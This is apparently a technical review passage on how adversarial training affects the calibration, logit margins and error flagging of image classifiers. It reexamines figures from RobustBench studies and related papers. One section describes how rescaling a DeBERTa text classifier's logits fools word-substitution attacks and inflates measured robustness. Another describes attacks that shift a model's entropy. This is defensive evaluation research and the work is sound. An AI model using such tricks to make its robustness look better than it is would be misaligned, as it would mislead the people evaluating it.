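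Suppose 60% of the training images withstand a change of 12 steps per pixel value before their label changes, and the other 40% withstand only 4. If the signed margin grows by $s$ per step, the clean margins are $12s$ and $4s$. An attack with a budget of 8 steps reduces them to $4s$ and $-4s$. The attacked images all get the same confidence, and 60% of the answers are right, so the loss is lowest when that confidence is 0.6. This requires $4s = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$.

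| Images | Share | Attacked margin | Attacked answer | Clean margin | Clean answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withstand 12 steps | 60% | 0.41 | right, confidence 0.60 | 1.22 | right, confidence 0.77 |
| Withstand 4 steps | 40% | −0.41 | wrong, confidence 0.60 | 0.41 | right, confidence 0.60 |

The classifier is perfectly calibrated on attacked images, where its mean confidence and accuracy are both 60%. On clean images, its accuracy is 100% but its mean confidence is only 70%. Most of this gap comes from the images in the second row. Removing the attack moves them across the decision boundary, which makes a wrong answer right without changing the confidence. Standard training on the same images would let $s$ grow without limit, because every clean margin is positive.

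This second mechanism is inferred from a toy model rather than found by experiment, but real networks have the accuracy gap it requires. One adversarially trained ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10, from the collection that Grabinski and colleagues studied, correctly classifies 87% of clean test images and 49% of attacked ones. If a network correctly classifies perhaps 55% of its perturbed training images and perhaps 85% of clean images, its confidence on the clean images would similarly tend to be lower than its accuracy.

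The linear model also predicts the temperature that would correct the underconfidence, if the margins follow bell curves. Let $\mu$ be the mean signed margin under attack, $v$ its variance and $c = \varepsilon\sum_j|w_j|$ the cost of the attack, and suppose the two classes are equally common. The log-odds that an attacked image with score $z$ belongs to class $+1$ are $2\mu z / v$. Training adjusts the scale until the score equals the log-odds, which means $v = 2\mu$. Removing the attack raises the mean margin to $\mu + c$ and leaves the variance alone, so the correct log-odds for a clean image are

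$$\frac{2(\mu + c)z}{v} = \frac{z}{T}, \qquad T = \frac{\mu}{\mu + c}$$

The best temperature is the mean attacked margin divided by the mean clean margin. This ratio is always below 1 if the network classifies more than half of attacked images correctly. For a two-class network that is 75% accurate on attacked images and 90% accurate on clean ones, the best temperature is 0.53. Without rescaling, the network's mean confidence on clean images would be about 82%.

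### What the logits look like in real networks

In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18 networks with standard and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using three random seeds for each. On CIFAR-10, the standard networks classified 94.5% of clean images correctly and none of the attacked ones. The adversarially trained networks classified 74.0% of clean images and 41.5% of attacked ones correctly.

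Adversarial training lowered both the largest logit and the logit margin. The margin is better evidence of lower confidence, because adding the same number to every logit changes the largest logit but not the probabilities. In the adversarially trained networks, the most common margins were close to zero and few were above 5. A margin of 5 limits confidence to 0.993, so these networks were rarely more confident than that. Margins in the standard networks were much larger and spread almost symmetrically around their average.

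The changes during training fit the idea that errors on attacked images keep the logits small. In standard training, the largest logits soon rose on nearly all the training images. In adversarial training, they rose on only some, and most stayed low until very late in the 200 passes through the data. They then rose on nearly all the training images too, but remained mostly low on test images. Adversarially trained networks overfit late in training, getting better at the attacked training images than at new ones. Once the network misclassifies few attacked training images, little stops the logits from growing. Seguin and colleagues also link the late rise to overfitting, but did not test this explanation directly.

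Their mathematical model supports the same conclusion. In it, training images with small margins and wrong answers help protect a network from large adversarial changes. But it also predicts that attacks reduce large margins more than small ones, whereas in the linear model an attack reduces every image's margin by the same amount. The linear model is therefore too simple to predict which images lose the most margin.

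If an attack lowers the margin by the same amount for every image, images with a clean margin above that amount should keep their label and the rest should not. The results are consistent with this prediction. A large clean margin was a strong sign that an image would keep its label in the adversarially trained networks, but not in the standard networks, as one would expect if the reduction exceeded nearly every clean margin there.

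Croce and colleagues searched for two images within the same 8/255 box whose outputs differed as much as possible, then divided the difference in output by the largest difference in any pixel value. For a linear classifier with one score, this ratio is exactly $\sum_j |w_j|$. Among CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, the standard one had the highest ratio at every layer. This agrees with the linear model, though some of the difference may only reflect the size of the outputs, since halving all the logits also halves the ratio at the last layer.

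Adversarial training also changes which images get high confidence. For each CIFAR-10 class, Seguin and colleagues ranked the test images by confidence and compared the rankings between pairs of networks. Between standard and adversarially trained networks, 11.8% of images differed in rank by more than half the length of the list, compared with about 1.1% between two adversarially trained networks. The adversarially trained networks tended to be most confident about objects on plain backgrounds, while the standard ones were confident about a wider variety of images. A single temperature is unlikely to account for so much reordering, so the two kinds of network probably rely on different features, like the two classifiers with 1,050 and 50 pixel values.

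Lower confidence does not by itself make a network robust. Seguin and colleagues trained new networks on clean images to reproduce the logits of an adversarially trained network, and the new networks gained much of its robustness. When they shuffled or averaged the lower logits before training and left the top ones unchanged, the new networks could lose some or all of that robustness. Some earlier defences only penalised large logits or trained on softened labels. According to several papers that Seguin and colleagues cite, those methods fail against stronger attacks unless training also perturbs the images.

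### Calibration in the RobustBench networks

Croce and colleagues measured calibration on clean images for the CIFAR-10 networks in the RobustBench collection. They computed the ECE with 15 bins and chose the temperature between 0.001 and 1,000 that gave each network the lowest ECE. Networks trained against per-pixel attacks had an average ECE of 21%, compared with 4% for the standard network. Most of these networks had a best temperature below 1, which means they were underconfident, as both mechanisms predict.

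A hypothetical example shows what an ECE of 21% could mean. A ten-class network with 85% accuracy gives every image a confidence of 0.64 and divides the rest equally among the other classes. Its logit margin is $\ln(0.64/0.04)$, or 2.77. Raising the confidence to 0.85 to match the accuracy requires a margin of 3.93, so the best temperature is 2.77/3.93, or about 0.7.

A network by Pang and colleagues had the worst ECE in the collection, 70%, but adversarial training is probably not the main reason. The network's accuracy is about 85%, so an ECE of 70% implies a mean confidence of roughly 15%, close to the 10% of a uniform guess. Its design normalises the features and weights of the last layer, which limits the size of the logits. If every logit lies between −1 and 1, confidence in a ten-class network cannot exceed about 0.45. Grabinski and colleagues trained the same design without adversarial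 training and found that it also had unusually low confidence. If the average ECE of 21% covers all 39 adversarially trained networks in the collection, leaving this one out lowers the average to just under 20%, so the general result does not depend on this network.

Only the standard network and a network by Ding and colleagues were overconfident in this comparison. Ding and colleagues' training adapts the size of the perturbation to each image instead of using a fixed budget. This exception may make sense if errors on attacked images keep the logits small, because a perturbation adjusted to what each image can withstand should leave fewer images far on the wrong side of the boundary. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

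Temperature scaling greatly narrowed the gap between the adversarially trained networks and the standard one, but did not close it. The choice of loss does not explain the remaining gap, because Croce and colleagues fitted the temperature to the ECE itself instead of the cross-entropy. In the bell-curve model, a single temperature would close the gap, but real margins are skewed and attacks reduce them more for some images than for others, so any single temperature is probably a compromise.

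### Networks trained against Euclidean attacks

Some networks are adversarially trained with a different limit on the attack. Instead of a ceiling on each pixel value, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. RobustBench uses a length of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1. In the linear model, an attack of length $r$ lowers the margin by

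$$r\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j w_j^2}$$

With 3,072 weights of equal size $m$, the Euclidean attack reduces the margin by about $28m$, compared with $96m$ for an attack with a per-pixel budget of 8/255. The Euclidean attack has the larger effect if nearly all the weight is on a few pixel values, but image classifiers usually use many. Training against these Euclidean attacks should therefore lower confidence less than training against the per-pixel attacks.

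Accuracy under attack suggests the same. When Croce and colleagues made their measurements, the best Euclidean network on CIFAR-10 correctly classified 95.7% of clean images and 82.3% of attacked ones, a gap of 13 points. The best per-pixel network correctly classified 92.2% and 66.6%, a gap of 26 points. If a network's confidence matches its accuracy on attacked images, a smaller gap means that confidence is less far below its accuracy on clean images.

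Most of the Euclidean networks were still underconfident and worse calibrated than the standard network, but one had an ECE of 1.41% without rescaling, compared with 3.71% for the standard network. Another had an ECE of 1.00% after rescaling, compared with 1.11%, but this difference is too small to mean much. As with the per-pixel attacks, the only overconfident networks besides the standard one were those trained to maximise the margin instead of to resist attacks with a fixed budget.

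All these calibration figures date from 2021, when every network in the collection was a variant of ResNet or WideResNet, two closely related convolutional designs. RobustBench's current leader on CIFAR-10 has a 20-point gap between clean and attacked accuracy, about half that of the ResNet-50 with 87% clean and 49% attacked accuracy. If the gap causes the underconfidence, the newest networks should be less underconfident than many of the older ones, and the average of 21% may be a poor guide to them.

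### A calibration figure that does not add up

Grabinski and colleagues report nearly the opposite result for clean images. They compared adversarially trained networks from RobustBench with standard networks of the same designs, and give these mean ECEs for CIFAR-10:

| Networks | Clean | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Adversarially trained | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

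The clean figure for the adversarially trained networks is close to the 21% from Croce and colleagues. But the clean figure for the standard networks is about 17 times the 4% that Croce and colleagues found for theirs, and simple arithmetic all but rules it out as an ordinary ECE. In any bin, the gap between accuracy and confidence is at most the error rate plus one minus the confidence. Averaging over the bins gives

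$$\text{ECE} \le \text{error rate} + (1 - \text{mean confidence})$$

A network with 95% accuracy and 97% mean confidence therefore has an ECE of at most 0.08. To reach an ECE of 0.67 with the same accuracy, its mean confidence would have to be 38% or less. Yet Grabinski and colleagues themselves describe the standard networks as highly confident in nearly everything, and most of them had clean accuracies between 86% and 96%.

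The figures also vary too little for an ordinary ECE, staying close to 0.67 in all three conditions. In the workshop version of their paper, Grabinski and colleagues show accuracies for the standard networks of roughly 78% to 95% on clean images, 65% to 80% under Square Attack and 4% to 18% under PGD. ECE is never smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. If mean confidence stayed at 95%, ECE would be at least 0.77 under PGD, but it could be close to zero on clean images for the most accurate networks.

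The paper's definition of ECE might explain the figure of 0.67. It raises each bin's gap to a power $p$, averages the results and takes the $p$-th root, where $p$ can be anything from zero to infinity. The ordinary ECE uses $p = 1$. With $p = 2$, the network with 95% accuracy and 97% mean confidence could reach at most 0.28, because no gap exceeds 1 and so the average squared gap is at most 0.08. With a very large $p$, the ECE approaches the largest gap in any bin, which could well be 0.67. But then the close match between the other clean figure, 0.19, and Croce and colleagues' ordinary ECE would be a coincidence.

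Another possibility is that the table mistakenly reports mean confidence on errors, which the paper calls "overconfidence". The workshop version describes adversarially trained networks as having lower overconfidence, and the later version changes this to lower ECE in the same sentence. A mean confidence on errors of 0.67 would be believable for standard networks on clean images. But 0.19 would be very low for adversarially trained ones, since confidence in a ten-class network can't fall below 0.10. This explanation therefore fits only half of the table.

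On CIFAR-100, adversarially trained networks have a slightly higher mean ECE under PGD than standard networks, at 0.231 compared with 0.216. This contradicts the table's caption, according to which their ECE is significantly lower on all kinds of image.

The 0.67 should not count as evidence that adversarial training improves calibration until someone reproduces it from the released networks. Elsewhere in the paper, Grabinski and colleagues write that adversarially trained networks are not always better calibrated, especially on clean images, but are consistently less "overconfident". That weaker claim fits the RobustBench results. Mean confidence on errors falls when a network becomes less confident in all its answers, including the right ones, so a network with a lower value can still be worse calibrated.

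### When extreme logits make a network look robust

The scale of the logits can also distort measurements of robustness. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number doesn't change the predicted class, so the same perturbations still cause errors, but an attack may no longer find them.

PGD relies on the gradient of the loss, which shrinks with the probabilities of the wrong classes. Suppose a two-class network has a logit margin of 6.9. Multiplying its logits by 100 raises the margin to 690 and lowers the probability of the wrong class to about $10^{-300}$. The 32-bit numbers that networks commonly use cannot represent positive values below about $10^{-45}$, so this probability rounds to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

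Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, demonstrated the effect on text classifiers. They took DeBERTa, a language model fine-tuned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and changed only its temperature. They then ran four attacks that alter words or characters in a review. The last four columns show accuracy under each attack, in per cent:

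| Version | Mean confidence on clean reviews | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.1% | 31.4 | 17.8 | 20.4 | 20.1 |
| Standard, logits scaled up | 99.98% | 37.7 | 54.4 | 59.3 | 65.6 |
| Standard, logits scaled down | 50.00007% | 31.2 | 21.0 | 25.2 | 32.2 |
| Adversarially trained with PGD | 97.6% | 33.7 | 19.9 | 26.7 | 26.1 |

The first three rows describe the same classifier, with the same answers and the same clean accuracy of 89.0%. Scaling up the logits made it look about three times as robust to three of the attacks, and far more robust than the version with real adversarial training. Scaling them down had a smaller effect. Several of these attacks use no gradients and instead rely on how the confidence changes when they replace a word. If the confidence barely moves from 50% or 100%, they get little information from each replacement.

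Training can also make a classifier look more robust than it is by accident, by making it overconfident. Raina and colleagues traced the apparent success of one adversarial training method to a step that normalises the gradients during training, which pushed confidence close to 100%. Adding that step to ordinary training, without adversarial examples, raised accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 17.8% to 47.2%. Most of the apparent gains disappeared when they recalibrated the classifiers before attacking them. They recommend adjusting the temperature in every robustness test, and describe an attacker who searches for the temperature at which the attack works best.

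Image classifiers can have the same problem, but the RobustBench results are fairly well protected from it because AutoAttack does not rely only on the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. Most of the adversarially trained networks are also only moderately underconfident, so their gradients are far from zero. A plain PGD result would be suspect for the network by Pang and colleagues, which has a mean confidence of about 15%, but its accuracy of 53.7% was measured with AutoAttack.

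Sharpening an underconfident network's probabilities after training does not reduce its real robustness. Robustness tests should still run the attack on the logits at several temperatures, or use a loss that does not depend on their scale, because sharpening can make a weak attack fail.

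## Which kind of network flags its own errors better

Adversarially trained networks flag their errors far better than standard ones on images attacked with PGD. On clean images the standard network usually does slightly better, and on shifted images which kind does better depends on the shift. Most of the direct evidence comes from Grabinski and colleagues, who compared the two kinds of network in pairs.

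### Seventy-one pairs

Grabinski and colleagues took 71 adversarially trained networks from the RobustBench leaderboard for per-pixel attacks: 49 for CIFAR-10, 17 for CIFAR-100 and 5 for ImageNet. They matched each with a standard network of the same architecture. They trained the standard CIFAR networks themselves, using one recipe for every architecture. That recipe worked poorly on ImageNet, so there they used standard networks that others had trained.

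Every network's answers and confidences were recorded on clean images, on images attacked with PGD, and on images attacked with Square Attack, which makes random changes within the perturbation budget until the predicted label changes. Unlike the attacks usually used in adversarial training, Square Attack does not rely on gradients, so it served as an attack that none of the networks had been trained on.

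Pairing the networks removes differences in architecture but not in training data. The standard networks were trained only on the original training images, even when their partners had extra data. In ten of the CIFAR-10 pairs and four of the CIFAR-100 pairs, the standard network is less accurate on clean images than its partner. For example, the standard version of WRN-70-16, a very large convolutional network, classifies 87.91% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while one of its adversarially trained partners classifies 92.23% correctly. The much smaller WRN-28-10 reaches 95.10% with standard training and no extra data, so the training recipe probably suited some architectures badly. Some standard networks also seem to be counted several times, since seven pairs list a WRN-34-10 with the same accuracy of 95.26%.

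These weak standard networks make the averages hard to interpret. On clean images, the two groups have very similar average ROC curves, and the standard networks do slightly better on precision-recall curves, which plot the same rankings in another way. Under PGD, the standard networks tend to be more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, while the adversarially trained networks still tend to be more confident in their right answers. For Square Attack and common corruptions, the adversarially trained networks predict their own errors better according to the paper's results section, but the two groups do equally well according to its discussion. Any average difference in these cases is probably small.

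### The results for one architecture

The paper also gives AUROCs for a few individual networks. These are the figures for WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, where the standard network is a strong one:

| Training | Clean | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.933 | 0.278 | 0.908 |
| Adversarial, by Carmon and colleagues | 0.885 | 0.964 | 0.982 |

The standard network's AUROC of 0.933 on clean images is normal for CIFAR-10, where Galil and colleagues measured values between 0.92 and 0.94. The adversarially trained network falls below that range. It also misclassifies 1,031 of the 10,000 clean test images (89.69% accuracy), compared with about 490 for the standard network.

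The AUGRC formula given earlier combines the two disadvantages. It gives 0.0043 for the standard network and 0.0160 for the adversarially trained one. Averaged over every possible coverage, a user would accept about 43 wrong answers on the clean test set from the standard network and about 160 from the adversarially trained one. Most of that gap exists because the adversarially trained network makes more errors. If it ranked its answers as well as the standard network does, the user would still accept about 115 wrong answers.

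Under attack the order reverses. AutoAttack reduces the standard network's accuracy to zero and the adversarially trained network's to 59.53%. If a share $q$ of the images a user receives are attacked this strongly, and the user accepts every answer, the two networks have the same error rate when

$$0.049(1-q) + q = 0.1031(1-q) + 0.4047q$$

which gives a $q$ of about 8%. If attackers alter more than one image in twelve, the adversarially trained network makes fewer errors. Rejecting uncertain answers should lower that break-even share, because it removes few of the standard network's errors under attack, which tend to be confident ones.

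### What the attacked columns compare

An AUROC "under PGD" can mean two things, and Grabinski and colleagues plot both. The first is computed with every image attacked, and it shows whether confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones under those conditions. The second compares right answers on clean images with wrong answers on attacked ones, and it shows whether a threshold that accepts ordinary right answers would also reject successful attacks.

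The two designs can give quite different results for the same network. Suppose a two-class network classifies four clean images correctly, and an attack takes 4 off every margin:

| Clean margin | Margin after the attack | Answer after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | wrong |
| 3 | −1 | wrong |
| 5 | 1 | right |
| 7 | 3 | right |

Confidence depends only on the size of the margin, not its sign. On the attacked images, the right and wrong answers have the same margin sizes, 1 and 3, so the AUROC is 0.5. Comparing the four clean right answers with the two attacked wrong ones gives an AUROC of 0.75.

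The paper's table of AUROCs doesn't identify the design. Its clean column can only be a ranking within clean images, which suggests that the other columns also rank within one type of image. Some arithmetic rules out the simplest alternative, at least for Square Attack. That attack has nothing to do on an image that the network already gets wrong, so those errors keep their confidence, and clean right answers beat them with an AUROC of 0.885. They make up at least a quarter of the errors under attack, because AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack, only raises the Carmon network's error rate from 10.31% to 40.47% at the usual budget. Even if clean right answers outranked all the other errors, the AUROC could be at most

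$$0.255 \times 0.885 + 0.745 \times 1 = 0.971$$

The table gives 0.982, so the ranking behind that column must either include only attacked images or leave out the images that the network misclassified before the attack.

If the ranking is within attacked images, 0.964 under PGD is surprisingly high, since PGD should also lower the margins of the answers that stay correct. This might be because some attack programs return the original image when they fail to change its label. In the four-image example, the answers that stay correct would then keep their margins of 5 and 7, and the AUROC would rise from 0.5 to 1. Grabinski and colleagues don't say whether their program does this, so the 0.964 may overstate how well confidence flags errors when every image has been altered.

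The standard network's AUROC of 0.278 under PGD depends less on these details, because the AUROC falls below 0.5 in either design when wrong answers are more confident than right ones. The paper's smaller standard network, the 18-layer PRN-18, gets 0.094. Kalita and Singh found the same reversal in 2026 with different standard networks, but they tested no adversarially trained ones, so their study confirms only the result for standard networks.

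AUROCs are high under Square Attack because the attack stops once the label flips, which leaves the image just past the decision boundary, where the network has low confidence in its wrong answer. Most of these errors can be detected from low confidence, even in the standard network.

### Overfitting to the training attack

Grabinski and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained networks overfit to the attacks used in training, because on the CIFAR datasets the standard networks were about as accurate under Square Attack, or more so. This conclusion is probably too strong. The standard CIFAR-10 networks kept roughly 65% to 80% accuracy under the attack, so it must have been fairly mild. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255 and 10,000 images, the result was very different:

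| ImageNet network | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.13% | 0.00% | 11.48% |
| ResNet-50, Engstrom and colleagues | 62.41% | 35.47% | 54.93% |
| ResNet-50, Wong and colleagues | 53.83% | 29.43% | 42.26% |
| ResNet-50, Salman and colleagues | 63.87% | 42.23% | 56.58% |
| WRN-50-2, Salman and colleagues | 68.41% | 44.75% | 61.29% |
| ResNet-18, Salman and colleagues | 52.50% | 31.92% | 43.81% |

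Every adversarially trained network was at least 3.5 times as accurate under Square Attack as the standard network, although none had trained on that attack. So their robustness carries over to it when the attack is strong enough to matter.

For the ImageNet networks, only precision-recall curves show how well confidence separates right from wrong answers. The standard network had the best curve on clean images. Under both attacks, WRN-50-2, the largest network, had the best curve and ResNet-18, the smallest, had the worst. Precision here seems to be the share of accepted answers that are right, which depends on accuracy as well as ranking. If confidence were uninformative, precision would equal accuracy, which under PGD was 44.75% for WRN-50-2 and 31.92% for ResNet-18. WRN-50-2 was the most accurate network under both attacks, so its lead may be weak evidence of better ranking. Accuracy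 does not fully explain ResNet-18's last place, because the ResNet-50 by Wong and colleagues was slightly less accurate under both attacks. The standard network got none of the 10,000 PGD images right, so it had no right answers to rank. Five adversarially trained networks are also too few for a general conclusion, as Grabinski and colleagues acknowledge.

### Why lower confidence on errors is not enough

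The paper's most consistent finding is that adversarially trained networks have lower mean confidence on errors than standard networks in all three conditions. This does not establish that they flag their errors better, because a confidence threshold works only if wrong answers score lower than right ones. A network that is less confident about everything also has lower mean confidence on errors, but may be no better at separating errors from correct answers.

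Suppose a two-class network has a logit margin of 5 on every right answer and 3 on every wrong one. Dividing all its logits by 4 gives:

| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original logits | 0.993 | 0.953 | 1.04 | 1 |
| Logits divided by 4 | 0.777 | 0.679 | 1.14 | 1 |

Mean confidence on errors falls from 0.95 to 0.68, but the network flags exactly the same errors as before. The ratio between the two confidences also improves. Grabinski and colleagues draw lines of constant ratio on their main plot and say that the adversarially trained networks have a more favourable trade-off even on clean images. Adversarial training is known to produce smaller logits, which could account for some or all of that advantage.

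A network can be less confident without being better at flagging its own errors. In the paper, the adversarially trained WRN-28-10 is less confident than the standard one, but its AUROC on clean images is also lower, at 0.885 against 0.933. Two unusual designs in the collection, one by Pang and colleagues and the other an ensemble of three ResNet-50 networks, follow the same pattern. Both are much less confident than the rest, with or without adversarial training, but their confidence in wrong answers is not much lower than in right ones.

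Low confidence on errors does help if the user can't choose a threshold for each network. Someone who always accepts answers with confidence above 0.9 will accept fewer errors from an underconfident network, but also fewer right answers. Raising the threshold on a standard network could have the same effect, except under an attack like PGD, where a higher threshold tends to keep the wrong answers.

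### Corrupted images

Grabinski and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 pairs on CIFAR-10-C at severity level 4 of 5. The adversarially trained networks generally had much lower mean confidence on errors, and for most corruptions they also tended to have better ROC curves. They did worse on fog, brightness, contrast and saturation, which change the range of colours in the image.

The accuracy results show a similar pattern. Under the heaviest fog, the standard network that Croce and colleagues tested was far more accurate than the adversarially trained ones, even though adversarial training can greatly improve average accuracy across all the corruptions. So in fog, an adversarially trained network is likely to make more errors and be worse at flagging them.

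Part of the reason may be that adversarial training covers only small changes to each pixel value. If a value is 60 steps from the middle of the range, halving the contrast moves it by 30 steps, well beyond a budget of 8 steps. Noise can also exceed the budget, but its random changes mostly cancel out when a network adds up many pixel values, while fog and contrast change large areas of the image in a coordinated way. No published study appears to have tested whether this explanation holds for the ranking of errors.

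The networks tested by Kalita and Singh were most overconfident on noisy images, so noise is also where a standard network most needs improvement. Adversarial training may therefore improve both accuracy and error detection for a camera that produces grainy images, but it could worsen both for a camera that often faces fog. A labelled sample of the expected images would be a better guide to which network to use than an average over all 15 or so corruptions.

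### Pooling and activation functions

Some components of a network may affect its confidence as much as the choice of training method does. One is downsampling, the step at which a convolutional network shrinks its internal grid of features. Ordinary downsampling can turn fine detail into false coarse patterns, an effect called aliasing, which also produces the wavy patterns in photographs of striped shirts. Grabinski and some of her co-authors had earlier developed frequency low cut (FLC) pooling, which keeps only the low frequencies when it shrinks the grid. The paper gives these AUROCs for it and for two other PRN-18 networks:

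| PRN-18 network | Clean | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, standard pooling | 0.896 | 0.094 | 0.835 |
| Adversarial training, FLC pooling | 0.890 | 0.983 | 0.992 |
| Adversarial training by Rebuffi and colleagues, standard pooling | 0.852 | 0.959 | 0.973 |

In this table, adversarial training has almost no disadvantage on clean images when the network uses FLC pooling. Pooling may not be the only cause, because the two adversarially trained networks were also trained differently. The FLC network trained on single-step attacks for 300 passes through the data, while Rebuffi and colleagues used a different method built around data augmentation. In a separate comparison of pooling methods, all with adversarial training, FLC pooling also performed best under attack, which makes an effect of pooling more plausible.

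The other component is the activation function, which each unit applies to its input. Most networks use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Dai and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with an activation function whose shape is learned. The network's AUROCs are 0.897 on clean images, 0.976 under PGD and 0.988 under Square Attack, all slightly higher than the Carmon network's. But it is less accurate on clean images, at 87.02%, and makes 1,298 errors there, compared with 1,031 for the Carmon network. The AUGRC formula gives an average of about 201 accepted errors, against 160 for the Carmon network, so the Carmon network would be the better choice for clean images despite its lower AUROC.

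Grabinski and colleagues call the evidence on activation functions sparse because it comes from one network. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, neither component made more than a marginal difference.

### The adversarially trained networks among the 523

The survey by Galil and colleagues seems useful as a second source because it includes pairs of ImageNet networks that have the same architecture and differ in training only in whether they were adversarially trained. Distillation improved AUROC and ECE more than adversarial training did.

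However, these pairs come from two methods that differ from the PGD training behind most RobustBench networks. AdvProp, by Xie and colleagues, trains on attacked images to improve accuracy on clean ones. It normalises clean and attacked images separately during training, and uses only the normalisation for clean images once the network is deployed. Ensemble adversarial training, by Tramèr and colleagues, trains a network on images attacked through other networks, mainly to defend against attackers who cannot see its weights.

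Neither method has to make every prediction hold against an attacker who has full access to the network and can change each pixel by a limited amount. That requirement seems to be what reduces confidence in RobustBench networks, so the size of the effect on AUROC in these pairs would not show whether PGD training is harmful.

The survey is more useful for checking whether less accurate networks get higher AUROCs because they make more errors that are easy to spot. Across the 523 networks, the rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was only 0.03, and the network with the best AUROC had the fourth-best accuracy. This suggests that lower accuracy doesn't automatically raise AUROC. Any such effect would make the standard network's lead on clean images in the WRN-28-10 pair more impressive, because that network makes fewer errors.

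### Images from outside the list of classes

A CIFAR-10 network must choose one of ten classes even for a photograph of a brick wall, where every choice is wrong. If confidence is a good error signal, it should be low on such images. Croce and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well confidence separates CIFAR-10 test images from unfamiliar ones. Unlike error-detection AUROC, this measure does not depend on whether the network classifies the CIFAR-10 images correctly.

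The unfamiliar images came from three sources: CIFAR-100, which has photographs of other objects and animals; SVHN, which has street photographs of house numbers; and a collection of textures. Networks trained against per-pixel attacks generally did worse than the standard network. Extra training data can help a standard network here, but it did not similarly improve adversarially trained networks.

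Adversarial training lowers confidence on familiar images as well as unfamiliar ones, so it doesn't necessarily make the two easier to separate. If a network's average confidence is 0.65 on images from its own classes and 0.55 on textures, the two groups may overlap more than they would at 0.95 and 0.75. Smaller logits are unlikely to be the full explanation, because rescaling alone often changes the ranking of images by confidence only slightly. Adversarially trained networks probably also rely on features that distinguish familiar from unfamiliar images less well.

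Networks trained against Euclidean attacks detected unfamiliar images about as well as the standard network. Another such network, by Augustin and colleagues, did better, but its training included unfamiliar images and rewarded low confidence on them, even under attack. The disadvantage therefore seems specific to training against per-pixel attacks with the usual perturbation limit.

This matters to users whose inputs include kinds of images the designers didn't expect. An adversarially trained network could be better than a standard one at flagging attacked pictures of cats but worse at flagging pictures of house numbers.

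### Evidence on entropy, and newer tests

Nearly all of these comparisons use confidence. In standard CIFAR-10 networks with outputs close to certainty, entropy would almost certainly give the same result, because the two scores rank images almost identically. The outputs of adversarially trained networks are much less certain, so the two rankings can differ more, and an AUROC of 0.885 for confidence may not hold for entropy.

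*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) examines how far an attacker can shift the entropy of adversarially trained networks, not how well entropy ranks their errors. It considers the full range of entropy that an attacker can reach within the budget. The attacker can raise entropy to make a right answer look uncertain, so that the user rejects it, or lower entropy to make an answer look more certain than it should.

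Adversarial training should help against the attack that raises entropy. With two classes, entropy is highest on the decision boundary, and a network that keeps its label throughout the budget keeps the attacker away from that boundary. The same argument fails for an attack that lowers entropy, because the lowest entropies lie far from the boundary. Suppose an attack can change the margin of a two-class network by at most 2:

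| Image | Starting margin and entropy | After raising entropy | After lowering entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 3, 0.28 bits | 1, 0.84 bits | 5, 0.06 bits |
| Wrong answer | 1, 0.84 bits | 0, 1 bit | 3, 0.28 bits |

In the last row, the attacker can cut the entropy of an existing error from 0.84 to 0.28 bits without changing any label. The error then has the same entropy as the correct answer had before the attack. Robust accuracy does not measure this, because the network gets the image wrong either way. An adversarially trained network with 89.69% clean accuracy makes over a thousand errors on the CIFAR-10 test set that an attacker could target this way.

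A newer experiment measured how adversarial training affects the detection of attacks through the logit margin. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, start from the fact that a limited attack can move the margin only so far. If $L$ is the fastest rate at which the network's outputs can change as the image changes, $\varepsilon$ is the Euclidean length of the attack and $c$ is a constant, then a successful attack must satisfy

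$$\text{clean margin} + \text{attacked margin} \le c L \varepsilon$$

An attack must first erase an image's clean margin to change the predicted class, and only its remaining effect can make the network more confident in the wrong answer. Since the clean margin of a correctly classified image is at least zero, every successful attack has a margin of at most $cL\varepsilon$, where $c$ is a constant, $L$ is the network's Lipschitz constant and $\varepsilon$ is the maximum perturbation size. A detector can therefore catch these attacks by rejecting every prediction whose margin is no larger than this bound. Nobody can compute a useful $L$ for an ordinary large network, so practical detectors estimate it around each image.

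On a standard VGG16 for CIFAR-10, with a Euclidean budget of 0.5, one of these detectors caught every successful attack in the test but also rejected 93.6% of clean images. When the network was adversarially trained with PGD at the same budget, the detector rejected 32.2% of clean images and still caught at least 99% of successful attacks. The improvement may come from adversarial training lowering $L$ proportionally more than it lowers logit margins. For example, an image with a margin of 2 that an attack can reduce by 1 is safer than one with a margin of 8 that an attack can reduce by 16. This explanation is likelier than the one Zhang and colleagues give, larger margins on clean images, because Seguin and colleagues found that adversarial training makes logit margins smaller.

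This result supports the main finding of Grabinski and colleagues with a different architecture, a different type of budget and a threshold that adapts to each image. It measures attack detection rather than the ranking of a network's ordinary mistakes, so it doesn't repeat their comparison. Rejecting a third of clean images would also be too much for most users. No one seems to have repeated the paired comparison on the newest RobustBench networks. These have a smaller gap between clean and attacked accuracy, which could make their confidence behave more like a standard network's.

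## Training and certifying confidence that holds under attack

In ordinary adversarial training, low confidence is a side effect, probably of the errors the network makes on attacked images. Some methods instead give the network an explicit target for its confidence, so that a threshold can reject attacked images or confidence matches accuracy. Others calculate how far any attacker could move the confidence within a given budget.

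### Training attacked images towards a uniform output

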